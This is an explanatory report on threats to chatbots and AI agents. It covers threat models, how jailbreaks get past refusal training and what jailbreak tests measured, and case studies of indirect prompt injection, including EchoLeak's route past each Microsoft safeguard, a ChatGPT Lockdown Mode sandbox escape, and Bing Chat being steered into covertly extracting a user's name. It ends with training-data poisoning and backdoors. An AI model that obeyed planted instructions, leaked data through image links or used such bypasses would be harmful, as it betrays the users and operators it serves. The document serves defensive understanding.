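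Attackers who have a model's weights can use its gradients, but it is less clear how much this helps them. Gradients were extremely effective against image classifiers, but text changes in whole tokens, and a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. One well-known gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce a 20-token ending for a request. Nasr and colleagues call gradient methods for language models unreliable and recommend attacks that work on the text directly. Withholding the weights prevents people from training away the refusals, but it probably protects less well against jailbreaks than the experience with images would suggest.

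### A threat model for a shop's chatbot

Suppose an online shop rents a closed model and builds a support chatbot on it. Customers sign in and ask about their orders. The chatbot can look up orders and issue refunds of up to £50 without staff approval. It also reads product descriptions, some of which come from outside sellers. The shop might list its attackers as follows.

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Budget |
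|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | A refund for goods they have kept | Chat from their own account | One evening |
| Fraud gang | The same, hundreds of times | Chat from many accounts, with automation | Whatever the refunds will pay for |
| Someone looking for a particular customer | That person's address | Chat from their own account, plus the person's name and email address | Weeks, and possibly a lot of money |
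| Outside seller | To have the chatbot send buyers to a fake payment page | The text of their own product pages, and an account for rehearsal | A few days |

Following Kerckhoffs, the shop assumes that all four know the system prompt, the refund rules and the tools the chatbot can use. An attack succeeds if the chatbot pays a refund that the rules forbid, shows anyone another customer's data, or passes on the seller's link. In NIST's terms, the search for an address is a privacy compromise and the others are integrity violations. The shop leaves theft of the model and tampering with its training data to the provider. It handles dishonest employees through its ordinary security, and floods of requests by limiting traffic.

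A defender can use the budgets to see where a modest defence may be enough. Suppose each attempt at a false £50 refund has a 2% chance of success, and a new account with a genuine order costs the gang £5. If the gang can keep trying from one account, it will succeed after 50 attempts on average and get £50 for little more than £5. If the shop locks the chatbot's refund function after three refused requests, the chance of success per account is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The expected return is then £2.94, less than the £5 spent on the account. Evtimov and colleagues recommend this kind of lockout because, in their tests, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt even when they knew every component of the system.

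The margin is thin, though, because a method that raises the chance per attempt to 3.5% makes the fraud profitable again, and one gang member may find such a method and share it. The lockout will also block some honest customers who ask three times because the chatbot misunderstood them. The shop could instead lower the £50 limit, or have ordinary software check that the carrier has recorded a return before any money goes out.

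Making an attack expensive or time-consuming is a poor defence against the person looking for an address, who may be a violent former partner and may not care how much money or time it takes. The shop should therefore assume that the model will eventually do what the attacker asks. Whatever the model requests, the software that looks up orders should return only the signed-in account's orders. The chatbot then has no other customer's address to reveal, and the remaining risk lies in the login system and the lookup software, which engineers know much better how to test.

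### Whether the assumed attackers are realistic

Critics have long complained that academic threat models describe attackers who don't exist. For years, researchers studying image classifiers made the standard assumption that an attacker knew everything about the classifier and could change each pixel only slightly. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios that papers used to justify this assumption. According to Evtimov and colleagues, Gilmer's group found no realistic case in which the change had to be too small to see, and found that simpler attacks would have worked in many cases.

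Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attackers who used gradients and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. They also obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and when the team examined some of the others, they found decades-old tricks. The team also went through 1,549 papers from leading security conferences and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

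*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and objects that academics carried out some of them on real products without malice, which leaves open who else would want to. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), network intruders have no access to the gradients of the software that detects them, and usually can't query it either.

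The absence of recorded incidents would be stronger evidence if companies were looking for them. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Almost none had tested their models against attacks before release, and none reported monitoring for attacks afterwards. Several misunderstood the attacks and so applied the wrong threat models. The sample was small and came from a freelancing website, and many participants built things like sales forecasts, which outsiders may have little opportunity to attack. Still, attacks on systems like theirs could easily go unrecorded. Apruzzese and colleagues say only that they can't yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

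Researchers who assume a strong attacker can argue that this covers weaker ones too. If the strong attacker can do everything a weak one can, a defence that holds against somebody with the model's weights will also hold against a customer with a chat window. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could still run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best.

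This logic holds only if the strong attacker can do everything the weak one can, and in image research that was often false. Somebody who knows nothing about a self-driving car's software can project a picture of a stop sign onto the road, an attack that Evtimov and colleagues cite. The standard academic attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier but could only make tiny pixel changes, so a defence against that attacker gave no assurance against projected images. Chatbot researchers can make the same mistake. Defending against an attacker who has the model's weights but can only add 20 tokens to a fixed request doesn't guarantee protection against a person who spends an hour persuading the model to comply.

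The bound is also useful in only one direction, because a defence that fails against a strong attacker may still stop most real attackers. This is why Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. The shop's lockout would fail against a gang with free accounts, but while accounts cost £5, the lockout may be enough to send the gang to another shop.

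## Attackers who want help or content that the provider forbids

The attackers in the shop's threat model wanted money or data from the shop and its customers. Someone who jailbreaks a general-purpose chatbot usually wants the model's knowledge and labour, for instance to write malware or plan a poisoning. The victims may never have used a chatbot, and they can't protect themselves by choosing a safer one.

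### Who does this

Hobbyists break chatbots for the challenge and the status, and they tend to publish what they find. The AI security nonprofit FAR.AI collected jailbreak techniques for the tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) from research papers, public code, and the forums and chat servers where enthusiasts trade methods. The team seldom copied a prompt word for word, because providers block prompts that circulate widely, but the idea behind a blocked prompt often still works when reworded. A hobbyist's post can therefore help a criminal even after the provider has blocked the original prompt.

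Criminals mostly want money, and many don't need a jailbreak, because a fraudulent email looks much like an honest one. Others ask for help with more than emails. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

State groups want intelligence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The operators posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences, and split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. Google described a similar pretext that month. After its Gemini model refused to help a user with links to China, the user claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got an answer. These lies work because real security researchers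 and competitors make the same requests.

Some attackers want to kill people. Timm and colleagues cite a soldier who used AI to plan a bombing in Las Vegas, a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, and a study of the terrorist group Boko Haram, which uses advanced models in combat and daily operations.

It is harder to say how much the chatbots added. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that the groups it had caught were mostly using AI to speed up old methods and had not gained new abilities from it. Anthropic's espionage case, a month later, fits that description less well, because by the company's estimate AI did 80 to 90% of the work. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting users who had used Claude for weapons development as well as hacking, surveillance and fraud, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Company reports cover only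 the users whom the company caught and chose to write about, so they show that misuse happens but not how common it is, and they probably miss the most careful attackers.

### Why refusal training can fail

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt gave two explanations for the failures of refusal training.

They called one of them competing objectives. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims seldom conflict in ordinary use, so the model gets little practice in choosing between them. An attacker looks for a request that the model can refuse only by breaking another instruction it has a strong habit of following, such as one about the form of the answer. An answer that begins by agreeing to help usually goes on to help, because the model bases each token on the text so far. Xu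 and colleagues similarly attribute the success of persuasive attacks to language models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a large part of the internet, including rare languages, program code and simple ciphers. Its safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary prose. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form but not recognise that it should refuse. A more capable model can be more vulnerable, because a weaker one can't decode the disguised request. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects.

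Some of the explanations have held up better than others. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, which ranged from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child abuse. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

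| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers or stock role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| A search that rewrites the request after each reply | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises were the classic way to exploit mismatched generalisation, but nearly 47,000 attempts with them produced only 17 harmful answers from Fable 5. Anthropic seems to have fixed most of that weakness, at least for well-known disguises. Persuasion and adaptive search still work, which suggests that competing objectives remain a problem, although adaptive search can find any kind of weakness. The search tends to succeed within one or two rewrites.

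Fable 5 resisted adaptive search better than Opus 4.8 largely because it declined to reply more often. Among requests that got a reply, the search succeeded about 10% of the time against either model. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst, but Franco attacked it with a newer attacker model than he used on the other two, so a stronger attacker may explain part of the drop.

Developers have also stopped relying on refusal training alone. Many models now reason before they answer, and Timm and colleagues write that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak because it has more chance to notice a manipulative framing. Developers also add classifiers outside the model. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Adam Gleave, who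 runs FAR.AI and has worked on such attacks for a decade, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The programme links his change of mind partly to the rise of reasoning models.

### When a jailbreak matters

The formal definition of a jailbreak covers both a trick that gets one rude poem out of a chatbot and a method that makes it write malware repeatedly. The harm from a jailbreak depends on how many requests it works on, how much the answers add to what the attacker could get elsewhere, and whether it keeps working while the provider is watching.

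OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks. It argues that if every exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would rise exponentially. That is true if a single failure ruins the job, because a method that works 90% of the time gets through 100 exchanges in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts. But an attacker can usually repeat a failed step. Completing 100 exchanges then takes about 111 tries with the 90% method, and 1,000 with a method that works 10% of the time. This is tedious, but the number of tries grows in proportion to the number of exchanges, not exponentially.

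Extra tries are riskier for an attacker when failed ones can lead to a ban. If, as before, each failed try has a 1% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker with the 90% method has about an 89% chance of finishing all 100 steps from one account. With the 10% method, the chance is about 0.02%, and an attacker who can continue the work on new accounts should expect about nine bans before finishing.

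Monitoring can also catch jailbreaks that get past the model itself. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak. With the safeguards running, the same attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after further repairs it never succeeded.

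Earlier research offered some reassurance because it found a "jailbreak tax", meaning that a jailbroken model gave worse answers than it otherwise could. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which the tax disappears as models become more capable, and the fall from 83.6% to 83.0% above is also very small.

How much an answer helps an attacker depends on what they already know and what other sources they have, including other chatbots. OpenAI's main biological concern is helping a novice make a known threat that they could not otherwise make, whereas an expert might learn nothing from the same answer. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to produce the examples of harmful answers to its test requests that it needed for its marking scheme. Attackers could therefore get some forbidden help even when closed models refused, though FAR.AI did not measure how accurate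 jailbroken answers are.

Suppose a cautious provider forbids all discussion of chemical weapons, and a user gets around the ban with a role-play in which the chatbot explains how nerve agents affect the body. This jailbreak hardly matters as a leak of information, because it gives the user one answer on a subject that any pharmacology textbook covers and brings them no closer to having a weapon.

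There are two reasons not to dismiss it yet. First, a chatbot can turn public facts into help that isn't public in practice, by selecting the relevant ones, putting them in order and explaining what went wrong when a step fails. OpenAI expects someone making a biological weapon to need this kind of repeated, tailored troubleshooting. Second, the answer may understate what the method can do. A responsible researcher will deliberately demonstrate a jailbreak on something harmless, and the same role-play might also unlock answers that aren't in any textbook. Anthropic replied to Pliny that a true jailbreak must give meaningful assistance, which is a sensible test for the answers in the screenshots, but a provider has to try the method on more serious requests to judge it.

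FAR.AI's researchers tried to avoid test requests that become innocent once the stated purpose is removed. For example, someone who asks how to get a gun for a shooting could simply ask how to get a gun. For half of the requests, outside specialists checked that the question made technical sense and had little legitimate use. The specialists agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with ordinary industry.

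### What FAR.AI's leaderboard measured

Providers mostly compare a new model's safeguards with its predecessor's, and there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across companies, as GovAI, a research organisation, notes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' leading models.

The team broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks. Some carry the harmful request, such as a document with a gap for the model to fill, while others add a persona, disguise the text or follow up on the first answer. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

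Each combination was first tested on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Combinations that unlocked at least half of a domain's requests were tested on 24 new ones, and those that passed this second stage were tested on all 72 requests in that domain (360 across the five domains). A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it unlocked at least 75% of the 72.

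| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Experience with attacks helped greatly against the weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. A company that tested Grok only with random combinations would have badly underestimated what a practised attacker could do. Random search and the expert did well in the same domains, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weak points more efficiently.

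The dollar figures are less certain than the ranking, because they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and they change with the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch announcement, puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24. A stricter calculation in the technical report, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, gives $206. Almost anyone could afford either amount. For biology, however, random search found no universal jailbreak even for Grok or Gemini.

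The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, because the cost of a jailbreak can't be measured directly until someone finds one. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, then with 95% confidence no more than about 0.3% of the pool would work, so an attacker drawing from that pool should expect to test more than 300 combinations before finding one that does. The bound applies only to random sampling from the pool, and an attacker with a better method might pay much less.

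FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum for the same reason. The team fixed its attacks in advance. It considers methods that adjust an attack to the target's replies especially effective against well-defended models, but left them out because running them on every request would have cost too much. Its automated judges also missed about 24% of the answers that human reviewers counted as jailbreaks, so the true counts are probably higher. The test can show that a model lacks defences that competitors already use, but not that it is secure.

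An attacker can get some harmful answers from a model with no known universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks three-quarters of a domain. In Franco's tests of Fable 5, adaptive search had to find new wording for each request and obtained harmful answers to 5% of his requests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the same model.

### What the AI Security Institute found

By contrast, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's system card. Finding them often took only hours, and some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

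The Decoder reported that the Institute had also found a universal jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and that finding it took six hours. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for that model either.

These results don't conflict, because the two groups used different methods and had different information. FAR.AI sent prepared messages through the ordinary programming interface. The Institute's experts could change their approach after each failure. They also saw the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that checks for misuse, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, all of which OpenAI hides from customers. An immediate verdict on every attempt greatly helps someone trying to get past a classifier. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI had switched off selected protections so that the Institute could attack the others separately.

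FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July. OpenAI had released the model on 9 July with repairs for the jailbreaks that the Institute had reported, so the Institute's attacks may account for some of the resistance that FAR.AI measured.

Most real attackers fall between these two tests. They don't see the classifiers' verdicts, but they can adapt, and some have months to work. FAR.AI's result better shows what somebody can do with public techniques and a small budget. The Institute's is more useful to a provider worried about a state group, particularly one that follows Kerckhoffs and assumes its design will leak. In February 2026 the Institute also published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. It needs only black-box access and is the kind of adaptive method that FAR.AI left out.

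All four models on the leaderboard now have successors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, citing tests by OpenAI and outsiders. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. The overview doesn't give the time an expert now needs to find a new jailbreak, which would be the most useful number for comparing Astra with earlier models.

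### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), new releases will wait until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that the setbacks have caused "costly delays".

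FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak in its tests of Fable 5, so Anthropic evidently wants more than that for its next models. This is reasonable, because the same jailbreak does more damage on a more capable model, so a safeguard that was adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next. The pause keeps Anthropic's newest capabilities from everyone, including attackers, but it doesn't affect models already on sale or other companies' releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and an attacker who fails with Claude can try those instead.

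## Attackers who turn the chatbot against its users or its operator

A jailbreaker can pick whichever model is easiest to break, but someone who wants a particular company's files has to attack the assistant that company uses, usually without an account on it. They can still email an employee and wait for the assistant to read the message. The assistant has permission to open the files and the attacker doesn't, so the attacker tries to get the assistant to use that permission on their behalf.

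### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this problem long before chatbots could read email. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a form the machine can run, and could choose a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers had let it write to any file there, including the billing records. When one customer chose the billing file for the debugging notes, the compiler overwrote the records. It had permission to change that file, even though the customer didn't.

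Hardy found no easy fix. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but some customers might have a good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then it would need an update for every new sensitive file. He traced the problem to the fact that the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and no way to state which it was using. His solution was to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. Customers would have to give the compiler a token for their output file, and they wouldn't have one for the billing file.

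An assistant with access to a mailbox is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the user's authority to search mail and open documents, but it also reads text from strangers and may follow instructions in it. Its position is worse in one way, because a language model receives everyone's words in one stream. A programmer could tell from the compiler's code which file it was writing for the company and which for the customer, but no line of code in the model separates the user's words from a stranger's.

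Capabilities don't solve the problem by themselves either, because the user has given the assistant access to the mailbox. The online shop's rule that its chatbot can look up only the signed-in customer's orders wouldn't help, because the victim here is the signed-in user, and the assistant opens only files that user is allowed to open. The harm comes from what the assistant does with those files on a stranger's instructions.

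### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. If any one is missing, the theft fails, because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the assistant, or no way to receive the data.

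The way out for stolen data is the easiest of the three conditions to overlook, because the assistant doesn't need a tool for sending messages. To show a picture from the web, a program has to request it from an address, and that address can contain stolen text. A link that the user clicks works the same way. Sometimes a single tool meets all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that could read public reports anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

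He also names 17 products in which researchers had found this weakness since April 2023, from companies that include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They had few other options, because an email assistant that can't see private mail or read messages from strangers isn't much use. But a vendor can block these routes only in its own product, and users who connect tools from several makers may create a combination that no vendor has checked.

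The rule covers only data theft. An assistant that can't send data out can still give its user a false summary, or delete files if it has a tool for that. The seller who wants the shop's chatbot to send buyers to a fake payment page doesn't need anyone's private data.

### The first systematic account

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Until then, most people had assumed that a chatbot's attacker would be the person typing into it. The team sorted the possible harms into categories taken from ordinary computer security: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service.

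The researchers tried several of these on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open. They put hidden instructions in a page on their own computer, then chatted as an ordinary user would. In one session, Bing Chat answered a question about the next day's weather, then asked about the user's plans and work. When it learned that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. It later offered them a link with the name encoded in it. The hidden text gave the model the goal and told it to avoid suspicion, but the model generated the conversation itself.

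The team ran other demonstrations on an assistant it had built on GPT-4. In one, a planted instruction got the assistant to save part of the attack in its long-term memory, so the attack took effect again in a later session. In another, an email got the assistant to forward it to everyone in the user's address book, which would make the email a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. Bing Chat's filters ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but they didn't stop the same kind of text when it came from a web page.

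Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they worked. Their own assistant ran on prepared content and couldn't contact real systems. An attack on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, became much less effective inside larger programs.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, documents and chats. Aim Labs called the weakness EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

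The attack starts with an email to an employee, who doesn't have to open it. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and gives the model what it finds, including the email and internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in this material and write it into the web address of a picture in its answer. When the employee's software tries to load the picture, the request carries the information to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't click on anything.

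Microsoft had safeguards at several points along this path. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains how his team at Aim Labs got past each one.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | The filter did not recognise every way of writing a link |
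| A list of approved sites for loading pictures | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |
| References to the documents behind an answer | The email included an instruction not to mention it |

The link filter and the list of sites are conventional software, and web developers have known about faults like theirs for years. The classifier's task was harder because most emails asking a colleague to compile documents are legitimate.

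The attack could reach anything in the model's context, which held the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, files and chats. An attacker couldn't copy the whole archive at once, but could have the model choose what was most worth taking. Ravia compares the model to a program that runs with more privileges than whoever is instructing it, which is very close to Hardy's compiler.

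According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the weakness privately in January, Microsoft began repairs by April and finished them in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. The changes included removing the links and pictures in question from outside content before that content reached the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it as 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

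Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system, though as far as anyone knows only the researchers used the attack. It also had close precedents. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, including Copilot itself. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, reported by a researcher in February 2024, that let a phishing email make Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link the user had to click. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, and six months later Aim Labs had a version that didn't need the click.

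Companies can't always see such a theft in their own records. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, let attackers have stolen data sent out from OpenAI's servers, so the request carrying it might never appear in the logs of the victim's browser or employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### A way out of Lockdown Mode

If a route for sending data out is the condition that vendors can most easily remove, it makes sense to offer a setting that removes it. OpenAI introduced such a setting, Lockdown Mode, for organisations in February 2026 and for personal accounts in June. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off features such as Deep Research and Agent Mode (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Conventional software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

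OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that a planted instruction can still reach the model and distort its answers, and that the company doesn't guarantee that no data will get out. Willison (2026) inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, replied that the mode makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful and suits people at higher risk.

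In November 2026 the security company Check Point described a way to bypass ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page it has written. The preview runs in a sandbox, an isolated area that can't read the rest of the application or contact the outside world without the user's consent. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that OpenAI had blocked direct attempts to open new windows from the preview, but the sandbox's settings still allowed pop-ups. A page could open one indirectly, and the new window was outside the sandbox and not subject to Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

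An attacker could exploit this through a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that in ChatGPT's older desktop application, talking to the rigged GPT was enough to send the user's messages to the attacker, with no click and no sign on the screen. OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible on 18 September, and Check Point confirmed that its technique had stopped working.

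This was an ordinary web programming fault, and a better-trained model would not have prevented it. That is partly encouraging, because engineers can delete a permission and be sure it's gone. But keeping data in requires blocking every route out, including routes through features that nobody thinks of as part of security. Outsiders found several such routes out of ChatGPT in 2026. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported one in March, in the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A week before the Lockdown Mode report, Parameter Labs described a different flaw in the same preview feature, which let an attacker take over the account of anyone who opened a shared conversation and clicked once on the preview.

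### What criminals have done so far

Researchers discovered EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Lockdown Mode flaw and reported them privately. To look for attempts by other people, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches were harmless, many of them research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google added a language model to sort them.

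Much of what remained posed little threat. Google, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, says it mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Some pages carried instructions to delete all the files on a visitor's computer, but Google thought the simple example it examined was unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though a relative rise is hard to interpret without the starting number.

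The security company Forcepoint found clearer signs of crime. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes one page with the full details of a PayPal transaction and instructions for any AI agent that can make payments. Another was designed to steer payments to a donation link. The same templates appeared on several sites, so Forcepoint suspected organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

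In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents. In October, Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Like EchoLeak, these attacks targeted the assistant through email, but they came from real criminals.

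All of this is evidence of attempts, since a scan can find a planted instruction but can't show whether any assistant obeyed it. Attackers can still profit from a low success rate, because one page can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents that can make payments read a page whose instructions worked two times in a thousand, roughly the rate in OpenAI's tests of Astra, about 20 would pay the attacker.

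The scans probably miss the most capable attackers. Google searched public web pages, excluding social media, and couldn't see private email. Its search also began by looking for phrases such as "if you are an AI", whereas the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it contained no such phrases. The evidence supports the claim that criminals have begun trying prompt injection, mostly crudely, but how much they have stolen with it is unknown.

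### When the operator is the target

Some attackers want the chatbot to do or say something against the interests of the company that runs it, like the job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar attack in real use, with text meant to get an advertisement past an AI ad reviewer. It was the first such case Unit 42 knew of.

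In the best-known early case, the attackers wanted only to embarrass the operator, Microsoft. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter. Within a day users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the weakness used in what it called a coordinated attack. The messages were damaging because Tay published them to strangers under Microsoft's name, and they would have done little harm in a private chat.

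Users have also turned customer service bots against the companies that run them. In December 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got its ChatGPT-based assistant to agree to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. The dealer didn't hand over the car. A month later the delivery company DPD switched off part of its chatbot after a customer got it to swear and write a poem about how bad the company was.

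A chatbot's promises can cost its operator money. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares for bereaved relatives. He hadn't attacked the chatbot, and he believed what it told him. Someone who gets a dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for one dollar knows that the dealer doesn't mean it, which probably makes their claim much weaker. An attacker might do better by asking for a discount that the company could plausibly have offered. If the chatbot can pay refunds itself, the company may lose the money before anyone argues about whether the promise was binding.

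### Poisoned training data

Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. To the extent that it did learn from its users, the people who abused it were also tampering with its training. Security researchers call this poisoning, which means planting data that a model will learn from in order to change how it behaves later. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

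Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each could be enough to poison a large language model. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes the largest experiments of this kind up to then.

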